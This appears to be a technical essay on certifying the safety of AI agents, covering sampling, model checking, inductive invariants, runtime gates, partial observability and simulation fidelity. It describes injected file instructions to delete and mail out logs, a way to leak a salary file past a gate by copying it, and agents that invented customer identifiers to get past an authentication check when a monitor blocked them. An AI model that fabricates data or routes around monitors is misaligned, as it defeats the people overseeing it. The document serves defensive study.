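Lin and colleagues argue that safety should be measured by search rather than sampling. Their experiments don't test this, because they compare BOA only with a single greedy run. They estimate that, for most of the models, BOA uses about as much compute as 10 to 20 sampled runs, so the natural comparison would have been with that many random runs. If a prompt leads to an unsafe result 12% of the time, 15 random runs have an 85% chance of including at least one unsafe result.

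Random sampling can also reveal many harmful answers that a greedy run misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

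The precision of an estimate from random runs depends on the number of runs and how often they fail, and doesn't get worse as the runs get longer. Very rare failures normally require a great many runs, but Angell and colleagues estimated rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference in probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that such estimates can become unstable if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that the original is prone to, because those failures receive enormous weights when they do appear.

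In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) combine sampling with some search. They sample only from the original model but regularly shift their budget towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the target failure. In their tests, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. But it produces an estimate, so an auditor who needs a proved bound still has to account for the whole tree.

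An auditor can also sample the long part of a run and search the short part that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, drawing 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and searching the possible answers after each chain, up to 32 tokens. The bounds on the answers were exact for each chain, though the chains were only a sample. On the coding task, some chains contained a draft that passed the security check. After 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, the search proved that the answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the security-critical line, which the model wrote only in its answer.

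## Can histories be merged, or depth removed by proof?

An auditor can often merge histories that lead to the same state, and can sometimes prove that an agent stays safe at any depth without searching the tree. In favourable cases, either method reduces the office agent's 10^115 trajectories to a few hundred checks. Both work best when the certificate covers everything the agent is permitted to do. Merging mostly fails for a certificate about one particular agent, because the agent's choices can depend on its whole conversation, and conversations almost never repeat.

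### Searching states instead of histories

Suppose the office agent must file ten documents and can do so in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and each is a different path through the action tree. But each document is either filed or not, so the folder can be in only 2^10 = 1,024 states. With 20 documents, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders and just over a million states.

A model checker is a program that searches these conditions, or states, instead of the paths. A state has to record everything that can affect what happens next. The checker starts from the initial state, lists the states that one action can produce, then lists the states that follow from those, and so on. It doesn't search the same state twice, much as a chess program reuses its analysis of a position when a different order of moves leads to it. The search ends when no action leads to a new state.

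For ten documents, the checker follows 5,120 actions, because each of the 1,024 states has five unfiled documents on average. The result holds for trajectories of any length, because every trajectory can only pass through states the checker has already examined.

The auditor usually writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Dantas and colleagues give the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which means that in every state (G stands for "globally"), an unauthenticated agent does not access data. The checker can test this rule by looking at each state once. Rules about the order of events take more work. With the standard method, the worst-case time grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the length of the rule.

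### When there are too many states

Some systems have far too many states even after merging. A system described by k yes-or-no facts can have up to 2^k states, so an auditor who tracks whether each of the company's 2,000 documents has left the building faces up to 2^2000 states, or about 10^602. This growth is called state explosion.

Running several agents together also multiplies the states. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a model of one agent's rules for actions, budgets and obligations. The model has 273 reachable states, and a checker confirmed that five invariants hold in all of them, including that the agent never makes a tool call without a permission token. The checker also found the shortest route to a violation in each of five deliberately broken versions of the model. Four such agents working independently would have 273^4 joint states,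 or about 5.6 billion.

One remedy, symbolic model checking, uses a formula to represent many states at once. "At most three of the ten documents are filed" describes 176 states, and the checker can calculate the effect of an action on all of them together. This saves work as long as the formulas stay short.

Partial-order reduction skips alternative orders of events when the order makes no difference. If the ten filings are independent and the requirement concerns only the finished folder, the checker can follow one order and visit 11 states instead of 1,024.

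Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k steps. The checker turns "some path of at most k steps reaches an unsafe state" into one large logical formula, and a solver tries to satisfy it. Any solution gives a path to a violation. If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps, and if every reachable state can be reached within k steps, it is safe at every depth. The smallest such k is ten for the ten documents and at most 272 for a model with 273 states. In larger systems, finding this k can be as hard as the original problem.

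### Language models without a memory

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, applies model checking to agents that use a language model to choose their actions. Their tool builds only the states that can be reached through the actions the language model chooses.

The researchers tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, a walker had to cross the slippery grid described earlier, and a trader in a simplified stock market had to avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the number of states each model could reach and the total time to build and check them:

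| Model | Taxi | Slippery grid | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 6 states, 34 s | 17 states, 15,276 s | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 states, 13 s | 17 states, 13 s | 691 states, 678 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 11 states, 7 s | 17 states, 3 s | 48 states, 10 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 states, 21 s | 17 states, 14 s | 94 states, 133 s |
| Mistral 7B | 11 states, 5 s | 4 states, 0.5 s | 48 states, 8 s |

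In the taxi task, Llama, Gemma 3n and Mistral were certain to run out of fuel, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek never did. However, two of DeepSeek's answers contained no valid action, and the tool uses a default in such cases, so DeepSeek's result applies to the model together with the software that reads its answers. In the stock market task, Llama went bankrupt with probability 0.15, and the other three models that finished never did.

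DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the grid. The tool checked 252 states in five seconds for a small neural network trained to drive the taxi.

The tool queries the model once per state and uses that answer for every route to the state. This is correct only if the agent is memoryless, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb therefore left earlier moves out of the prompt and fixed the random seed, so identical prompts got identical answers. An agent that remembered its route might go left on one visit to a cell and right on the next. The grid has only 17 states, including one for having fallen in. But each move can have three outcomes, so an agent with a memory could have up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 moves.

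### Why a conversation prevents merging

Most language-model agents do have a memory, because each prompt contains the conversation so far, including the request, the agent's calls and the responses to them. The conversation is therefore part of the agent's state. The office agent can file its ten documents in 3,628,800 different orders. Each order leaves the same folder but a different conversation, and the agent might act differently after each one. Counting unfinished conversations as well, there are 9,864,101 states instead of 1,024, and the checker must again search the action tree. Even a time stamp in a server's reply can make two conversations different.

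Chess has a milder form of this problem, because castling rights and draws by repetition depend on earlier moves. But the rules of chess specify which facts about the past matter. Nobody can list those facts for a language model, since any sentence in the conversation might influence its next action.

The problem disappears if the certificate covers every agent with the same permissions, because the auditor then doesn't have to predict the agent's choices and can ignore its memory. The state only has to include the facts that change what an action does or whether it is harmful. For the salary leak, three states are enough: the agent has not opened the file, has opened it but not leaked it, or has leaked it. Every action sequence in the office agent's tree stays within these three states, and a rule that blocks outside mail in the second state prevents the agent from entering the third.

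Baheri and Wei (2026) generalize this approach in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They replace the conversation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the task. Assuming that these facts and the next action determine the probabilities of what follows, they prove that an agent with a perfect memory can't be more likely to cause harm than the worst agent that considers only these facts and the number of steps left.

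Baheri and Wei tested a filter built this way in a simulated file system. It blocked about 4 of the 96 relevant combinations of state and action. They ran it with a scripted agent and with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, each at two levels of randomness. In some episodes, a file contained instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes without the filter, while no agent caused harm in 1,050 episodes with it.

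The assumption fails if the facts leave out something important. Baheri and Wei looked for such gaps by checking in the logs whether the next state still depended on the previous state after accounting for the current state and action. They found no sign of this in the 15 combinations with enough data. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a dependence in 4 of 7. They point out that the test can refute a choice of facts but can't certify one. It can miss effects from further back in the conversation and can't examine actions that never appear in the logs.

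### How long a plan can current verifiers handle?

The limit of 5 to 30 actions mentioned earlier comes from 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues selected after searching six databases in May 2026. None of these studies demonstrated model checking on realistic software tasks, which can take hundreds of actions.

The exponential growth behind this limit is expected if each state contains the agent's memory and earlier tool calls, which the review says is common in such models. If each state instead contains a fixed set of facts, a longer plan adds no new states once the checker has found every possible one. The limit of 30 actions therefore does not apply to every kind of certificate.

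One program in the review, AgentProof, can check a workflow with 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows in its test, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. But developers have to specify the whole workflow in advance, while most deployed agents choose each step as they go. Programs that monitor a running agent don't need the workflow in advance. The computation they need per action can stay constant however long the task is, but they check at most a few steps ahead.

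The evidence behind these findings is thin. Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims and gave seven the lowest rating for certainty, usually because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow setting. When they repeated their search in September, they found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed, so someone may already have verified longer plans.

### Proof by induction

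Induction removes depth from the problem entirely. The auditor chooses an invariant I that rules out every unsafe state and proves two statements:

I(s₀), and I(s) ⇒ I(s′) for every permitted step from s to s′.

In words, the invariant holds in the initial state s₀, and if it holds before a permitted action, it holds afterwards whatever the environment's response. It therefore holds after any number of steps.

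The office agent has 40 actions with 5 possible responses each, so the second statement has 200 cases, however many rounds there are. Each case needs a proof about every state that satisfies the invariant, which may be much harder than labelling one trajectory. But one proof can cover a payment of any amount to any recipient, so free text and large numbers don't add cases.

Suppose an agent has a spending limit of $1,000, and S is the total it has spent so far. A program between the agent and the bank, called a gate, permits a payment of x dollars only if x is not negative and S + x ≤ 1,000. S starts at 0, and only permitted payments change it. Each one changes S to S + x, which the gate has already checked is no more than 1,000. The agent therefore can't spend more than $1,000, however long it runs. The $100 cap on each payment in the earlier example limited the total loss only because the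 number of rounds was fixed.

Now suppose that a payment takes two actions: the gate approves it, and the agent executes it later. A gate that still compares S + x with the limit would approve two payments of $600 while S is 0, and the agent could then spend $1,200. The attempted proof reveals this mistake, because S ≤ 1,000 can be true before an execution and false after it. To repair the system, the designer also keeps track of R, the total of all approved payments that are still unpaid, and the auditor uses the stronger invariant S + R ≤ 1,000:

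| Action | When the gate permits it | Effect on S + R |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a payment of x | x ≥ 0 and S + R + x ≤ 1,000 | Rises by x, to at most 1,000 |
| Execute an approved payment of x | The payment is still unpaid | None: S rises by x and R falls by x |
| Cancel an approved payment of x | The payment is still unpaid | Falls by x |
| Anything else | Always | None |

R is never negative, so S also stays at or below $1,000. Finding an invariant that holds after every action is usually the hardest part of such a proof. If one of the cases fails, the agent may still be safe, because the invariant might break in a state that no trajectory reaches.

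Several recent systems for language-model agents rely on this argument. In *ToolGate* (2026), every tool has a contract that specifies what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. If the contracts are correct and the starting state satisfies the invariant, every reachable trajectory is safe. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves a similar theorem for all reachable states. Its proof depends on checking the state that an approved action produces. Checking only the action and the state before it would give a weaker theorem.

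### Programs that check each step

Nguyen's *VerAct* has a language model propose each action and a separate symbolic program decide whether it is safe, using constraints such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the timing of events or made arithmetic errors.

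If the symbolic program is correct, the experiment should produce zero violations, so it mainly tests whether the software works as designed. Without the proof, zero violations in 28,080 independent episodes would give a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of about one in 9,400 episodes.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to certify whole trajectories. For each step, the certificate contains proofs that the required conditions held before and after the action and that the step began in the state where the previous one ended. The conditions can include limits on money spent or files deleted. A trajectory with a step that breaks a condition cannot receive a certificate, and the gate blocks such a step before it happens.

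Koomullil tested the gate on a file-organising agent that ran on GPT-5. Koomullil originally planned to trick the agent with malicious instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The Lean gate blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that deleted or changed files.

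*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's workflow before it runs. The check confirms that earlier steps provide everything a later step requires, assuming the language model carries out each step as described. Workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94% on programming tasks and questions about research papers, which is evidence that the check finds design faults. The check doesn't protect against a model that fails to carry out a step as described, so *Lean4Agent* also tests afterwards whether the assumption held, in some cases with another language model as the judge.

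### Harm that the rules permit

A proof covers only the written rules. Six unsafe actions passed Koomullil's gate. Five were deletions within a budget of five files, and the gate correctly blocked the next deletion. The remaining unsafe action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on their age. All six actions complied with the written rules, so the proof was correct even though Koomullil had classed them as unsafe.

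Permitted steps can also combine into a harm that nobody foresaw. Suppose the gate blocks all outside mail once the office agent has opened the salary file. The agent could copy the file under a new name without opening it and mail the copy. The invariant "no outside mail after opening the salary file" would hold throughout the leak. A designer who thinks of this can track copies as well, but proving the invariant will not reveal that the rule is missing. Similarly, if four agents each have their own $1,000 limit, every proof can be correct while the company loses $4,000.

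Translating rules into formal language introduces further errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, but a verifier that receives a wrong formula can still approve an unsafe plan.

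People can check the translation by hand. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft rules for three sets of tasks, then compared the drafts with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas for each set. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited their results.

### Does restricting an agent make it useless?

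A gate that permits only stopping is perfectly safe, but the agent can't do any work. Less extreme restrictions can also keep agents from completing tasks. In the study by Dantas and colleagues mentioned earlier, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents completed few tasks safely. They attribute the failures mainly to made-up customer identifiers. When the monitor blocked an agent's direct route, the agent invented an identifier to get past the authentication check, and often kept trying new ones until it was stuck.

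He and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the agent a safe route in advance. The language model first writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every tool call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that all its paths obey the policy. A monitor checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the plan shows the agent which permitted steps remain.

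In 207 tasks with four models, their system committed no violations. It also completed more tasks without a violation than the best of four alternatives, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and type of task. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%.

The verified plan alone could not guarantee compliance because the agent sometimes departed from it. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations with verified plans. Adding the monitor removed all 12 and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%.

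On a set of longer tasks with files and documents, the restrictions did reduce the number of tasks completed. Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With He and colleagues' system, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. A company that counted only finished tasks would see a loss, although the unrestricted agent broke rules in more than half of the tasks it finished.

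The filter's effect on task success also depends on how the agent reacts to being blocked. In Baheri and Wei's file system, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, at its least random setting, tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked this, the model went back to get confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. At the same setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter version began every episode with the forbidden action and never completed a task.

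## What happens when outcomes are random or partly hidden?

When chance decides what follows an action, an auditor has to average over the possible outcomes. A search can skip an outcome only if its effect on the average is bounded. When the agent can't see part of its environment, finding a safe policy becomes much harder, and in some cases no computer program can do it reliably. Both problems are milder for an auditor who only has to judge one fixed policy in a small, known environment.

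### Chance nodes

In backgammon, the players choose their moves, but the dice determine which moves are legal. A game tree represents a roll as a chance node, with one branch for each result and a probability on each branch. Expectiminimax, which Donald Michie proposed in 1966, extends minimax to such trees by giving each chance node the probability-weighted average of its branches' values.

If each of m moves offers b choices and has n random outcomes, expectiminimax examines b^m × n^m leaves. For ten rounds of the office agent, this is 40^10 × 5^10, or about 10^23, which is the whole tree. Backgammon has 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each. A program that knows its own roll and looks three turns beyond it has to consider 20 × (21 × 20)^3 positions, or about 1.5 billion. (The lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Expectimax* give this product as 1.2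 billion.)

According to the same slides, the probability of reaching any particular node shrinks with depth, so stopping the search early does less harm to a backgammon program. TD-Gammon played at world-champion level with a search to depth 2 and a very good way of evaluating positions. An auditor can't use this reason to stop early, because a leak that happens once in a million runs barely changes the agent's average result but may be what the audit has to rule out.

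### When an average allows a cutoff

In the small game tree described earlier, a single reply that scored 3 was enough to reject Max's move B, because Min could always choose that reply. At a chance node, neither player chooses the outcome, so even if the first one scores low, the others may score high enough to raise the average. The search can stop early only if there is a known limit on how high those scores can be.

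Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, therefore used known limits on the scores. Suppose safety scores lie between 0 and 1, and an action's likeliest outcome, with a probability of 0.9, scores 0.2. The other outcomes have a total probability of 0.1 and can't score more than 1, so the action is worth at most

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

If the search has already found an action worth 0.3, it can skip the other outcomes. If the best alternative is worth only 0.25, it has to examine them. The first outcome contributes 0.18, so the others must average more than (0.25 − 0.18) / 0.1 = 0.7 for this action to be better. The search can stop as soon as it proves that their average is no higher than that.

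In general, let s be the sum of probability times score over the outcomes already examined, and r the total probability of the rest. If all scores lie between L and U, the node's value lies between s + rL and s + rU. Suppose the score is the money an agent loses, written as a negative number with no lower limit. Then U is 0, so the search can still reject bad actions. But there is no L, so an unexamined outcome with a probability of one in a billion could make the average loss arbitrarily large. The search therefore can't prove that an action is acceptable until it has examined all of that action's outcomes.

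Ballard tested two versions of the method on trees in which a player moves, a chance event follows, and the opponent replies. Star1 examines the outcomes one at a time. Star2 first looks at one of the opponent's replies to each outcome. Since the opponent could choose that reply, its score is an upper limit on the outcome's value, and usually a tighter one than U. With 40 branches at every node, the tree has 64,000 leaves, and the two versions examined this many:

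| Method | Best order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Star1 | 45,320 | 50,425 |
| Star2 | 2,732 | 22,390 |

Ballard estimated that Star2 could reduce backgammon's branching factor from 400 to about 34 with perfect ordering. The same calculation with Ballard's average for random ordering gives 167.

Most of Star2's advantage comes from the opponent's freedom to choose. An audit of a fixed agent against random responses has no opponent and no alternative action to compare with, so the auditor can only compare the average outcome with a required standard. The search must cover outcomes that make up nearly all the probability before it can pass the agent, as with the search by likelihood described earlier.

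### Sampling the outcomes

According to *Rediscovering \*-Minimax Search*, game researchers apparently forgot Ballard's algorithms after 1983, and most programs for games of chance relied on sampling. Sampling is also the natural choice when an action has too many outcomes to list, such as a web search, which could return almost any text.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the planner has only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The planner tries each of k actions C times, does the same in every state that results, and continues to a depth of H, the horizon. It then works backwards, averaging over the C samples for each action and picking the action with the highest average. This takes on the order of

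(kC)^H

calls to the simulator. The number of samples, C, depends on the horizon, the range of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. An opinion poll works for the same reason: the sample it needs hardly depends on the size of the country. A few samples give a poor picture of which states can follow an action, but a good estimate of their average value.

The computation required still grows exponentially with the horizon H, and Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid this in general. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each node and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing higher in the tree indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try a number of paths proportional to 2^H. When H is 50, the tree has about 10^15 paths.

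The guarantee can also require a very large C. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, extended the result to games with an opponent. They proved that with c samples per action, k actions, d rounds and scores of size at most v, the estimate is within λd of the true value with a probability of at least

1 − (2ck)^d × exp(−λ²c / 2v²).

For the office agent, with 40 actions, ten rounds and scores between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence requires about four million samples per action. The sampled tree would have about 10^82 leaves, far more than the 10^23 in the full tree with five responses per action. Much smaller samples worked well in the four games Lanctot and colleagues tested, but a program can play well without such a guarantee. An error of 0.1 is also far too large for most audits, because it could hide an action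 that causes harm one time in ten.

### Why one fixed policy is cheaper to judge

A planner has to compare every action in every state it reaches, and the value of each action depends on the choices that follow. This is why k appears in (kC)^H. An auditor who judges a fixed agent can let the agent choose its own actions, so a run of T rounds needs only T calls to the simulator. In the tree with one hidden reward, a deterministic agent follows a single path, so the auditor can learn whether it finds the reward with 50 calls. If outcomes are random, the auditor needs many runs, but the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the task.

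If the environment is small and its probabilities are known, the auditor can use a model checker instead of sampling. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses Storm, which can also compute the lowest and highest probabilities of failure possible under any policy. If even the lowest is unacceptable, retraining the agent can't reduce the probability enough, and its owner has to change the task or the environment.

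### When the agent can't see the whole state

Storm's standard calculation of the lowest probability assumes that the policy can depend on the complete state. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) notes that in many systems the policy should depend only on what the agent knows. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states, actions and probabilities, and it assigns an observation to each state. The agent can't tell apart states that produce the same observation.

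Suppose the office agent has to save a salary summary in a shared folder. One folder in ten is open to outsiders, but the agent can't see the settings. An agent that could see them would save only in closed folders and never leak the summary. The office agent leaks it in 10% of runs if it always saves. An auditor who gave the policy access to the full state would calculate a minimum leak probability of zero, but the office agent can achieve that only by refusing the task.

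The agent can still learn from indirect evidence. Its belief is the probability it should assign to each state, given everything it has observed. Suppose outsiders have commented on documents in half of the open folders and in 2% of the closed ones. If the agent sees such a comment, the probability that the folder is open rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74.

A planner can treat beliefs as states, but even a small environment can have infinitely many beliefs. Storm therefore explores only some of them. The tutorial's example is a version of the board game Orchard in which someone steals random fruit before the game starts. Checking this version took significantly longer when the policy had only partial information.

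### Finding a policy and checking one

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the difficulty of finding the best policy for a limited number of steps depends on how much of the state the agent sees. If it sees the full state, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing and PSPACE-complete if it sees part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known methods for them take exponential time in the worst case.

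Planning is harder with partial information than with none because the agent can react to what it sees. A plan made without observations is a list of actions, but a plan that uses observations may need a different action for every possible sequence of them, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit: no program can determine, for every such environment, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also holds when the only aim is to avoid bad states. An auditor therefore has no general method for proving that a task can't be done safely.

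These results are about finding a policy. Checking one can be much easier, as Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*. If a policy has finite memory, each combination of environment state and memory state becomes one state of a Markov chain. A model checker can then compute the probability of staying safe forever, in time polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the memory.

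In their example, a robot on a grid of 12 cells sees only the colour of its cell, and each move has a 10% chance of leaving it where it is. The policy is to move right three times and then go back and forth between safe cells. It needs four memory states, so the chain has at most 48 states. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9^3, or 0.729, and in that case the robot stays safe forever.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a threshold, some policy with finite memory does too. A program that checks all finite-memory policies one after another would therefore eventually find a good one if it exists, but would run forever if none does. Their method is faster in favourable cases. An unverified planner suggests actions, a learning algorithm builds a small policy from them, and Storm checks the result. If the check fails, the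 algorithm uses the failed runs to improve the policy. Because Storm checks each policy, the planner's mistakes can waste time but can't cause an unsafe policy to be accepted.

A language-model agent also has a finite memory, because the model can read only a limited amount of text. But each conversation can be a separate memory state, so there are usually far too many states to check. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing a policy's exact expected reward in a POMDP is complete for PP, a class of problems between NP and PSPACE, even when the policy has a short description and runs for a finite number of steps. An exact check is practical only if the auditor can reduce the agent's memory to a manageable number of states. Otherwise the auditor has to sample runs.

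### Averages and the worst case

An auditor who assumes the worst possible outcome of every random event doesn't need to know any probabilities, but can't distinguish a small risk from a large one. On the slippery grid in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Llama 3.2 3B fell into the water with probability 0.97 and a small neural network trained for the task did so with probability 0.18, so both fail a worst-case test.

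Averages can be misleading when a harm is rare and very large. Suppose one payment agent wastes $100 on every task, while another wastes nothing but has a one-in-a-million chance per task of losing $50 million. The second agent has the lower average cost, at $50 per task. At 5,000 tasks a day, however, it will lose $50 million once every 200 days on average, and later savings won't help a company that can't survive the first loss. The comparison also depends on a probability that is hard to measure. If the true risk is three in a million, the second agent's average cost is $150 per task, and the first agent is cheaper.

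A strict worst-case standard would rule out nearly every useful action, since almost any of them could conceivably go badly wrong. A workable compromise is to set a maximum probability for each kind of grave harm and compare average outcomes only among agents that stay below every limit. Graver harms need lower limits, which require the auditor to account for more of the tree.

When information is hidden, the auditor faces the same choice between an average-case and a worst-case standard. Saving the salary summary in a shared folder leaks it one time in ten on average, but a worst-case auditor would forbid the save because any folder might be open. A gate that checks the folder's settings and blocks saves to open folders would satisfy both standards, and the auditor would no longer need to know how many folders are open.

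## What happens when the auditor does not know the whole tree?

If an agent or its environment can do something that the auditor's tree leaves out, the certificate may be false even if the auditor has searched the entire tree. Even when information is hidden from the agent, the auditor can know every possible state of the environment. But for deployed agents, the auditor usually has no complete list of actions, responses or states, and a longer search rarely fills the gaps.

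### Actions that nobody can list

Suppose the office agent's owner gives it a 41st action, which runs any program the agent writes. This adds one line to the auditor's list, but that line covers a huge number of actions. With 95 printable characters, there are about 10^1978 possible texts of 1,000 characters. Most are not valid programs, but a valid one can read files, send mail and start other programs, all in a single step of the tree. Reading the program first doesn't always help, because Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as mail a file. An agent that can install software or connect to new services also gains actions during the task, after the auditor has drawn the tree.

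Even when the tools are fixed, test suites miss many ways of misusing them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined three safety benchmarks in 12 simulated environments. From each benchmark, the researchers extracted a short list of rules that prevented all of its known failures when added to the agent's instructions. They then had a language model work out sequences of tool calls and write requests that might make those sequences go wrong. In one kind of failure, a search returns several matches and the agent picks one without asking. With all the rules in place, agents still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases, and this share grew as the researchers generated more cases.

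The figure is only a rough measure of what the benchmarks miss, because an agent may also have failed by ignoring a rule that did apply. The main test used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may ignore such rules more often than current models do. Chen and colleagues do not claim their method finds every failure, since they consider the space of unsafe interactions unbounded.

More search therefore finds more failures but never finds them all. Restricting what the agent's programs can reach works better. If they run on a separate machine that has no network connection and holds only copies of the files the task needs, the auditor doesn't have to predict what each program does. A gate only has to check what leaves the machine.

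### Simulated tools and simulated people

Auditors can't let an untested agent loose on a company's real mailbox, so they use copies or simulations. How accurate does a simulation have to be? Suppose that in each round it gives a different response from the real environment with a probability of at most δ. Over T rounds, a simulated run and a real one then diverge with a probability of at most Tδ, so the probabilities of an unsafe run satisfy

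|p(real) − p(simulated)| ≤ Tδ.

For a 50-round task, keeping the error in p below one in 10,000 requires a δ of at most two in a million. A cruder simulation may be good enough if its mistakes affect neither the agent's behaviour nor the judge's label, but the auditor would need evidence of that.

Many simulations use a language model to imitate the tools, and these are far less accurate. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the exact state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, then asked them to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The test had 400 calls from 167 environments. The models predicted the new state correctly 99 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. The best model was right in 72% of cases with a single change, but no model was right in more than 4% of cases with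 five changes.

The test was strict, because one wrong detail made the whole state wrong, and some details, such as clock times, cannot be predicted without running the tool. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But many of the errors would be hard for an auditor to notice. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave the tool's reply exactly right in 50 to 64% of cases. An agent could read that it had moved a file correctly while the simulated folder was in the wrong state, and a judge given only the conversation would miss the error.

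This problem calls for a better model of the environment. The safest choice is to run the real software on copied data. If that is impossible, the auditor can record how the software behaves and build a simulation from the recordings. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested this approach on 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Simulated tools based on recorded behaviour gave responses roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those from tools based only on the documentation. The documentation-based tools returned generic error messages. Fifty interactions can expose a poor simulation, but they can't establish the accuracy that a strict certificate needs, because even 50 perfect matches would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a δ of almost 6%.

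People are harder to simulate than software. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks where a language model normally plays that part. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

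These results show that an agent tested on cooperative customers rarely reaches the parts of the tree where a customer is vague or angry. They concern task success, so they do not show how much a simulation would understate the risk of harm. The participants were playing a role, and customers with real money at stake may behave differently. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulated customer to act more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to those people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and checking a smaller set of tasks with people.

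### A world that changes during the run

In the earlier example of the salary summary, a gate checked a shared folder's settings and blocked the save if outsiders could open the folder. Suppose a colleague opens the folder to outsiders between the check and the save. The gate works as designed, but the summary still leaks. The auditor's model was wrong because it included only changes made by the agent.

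*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes real environments as open-ended and continuously evolving, and finds that simulations usually offer only a limited range of situations. An auditor can add some outside changes to the tree. If a colleague may or may not change the folder's settings in each round, a ten-round task has 2^10, or 1,024, times as many trajectories. For a model checker that merges histories, this addition at most doubles the number of states, because the folder's setting is one yes-or-no fact.

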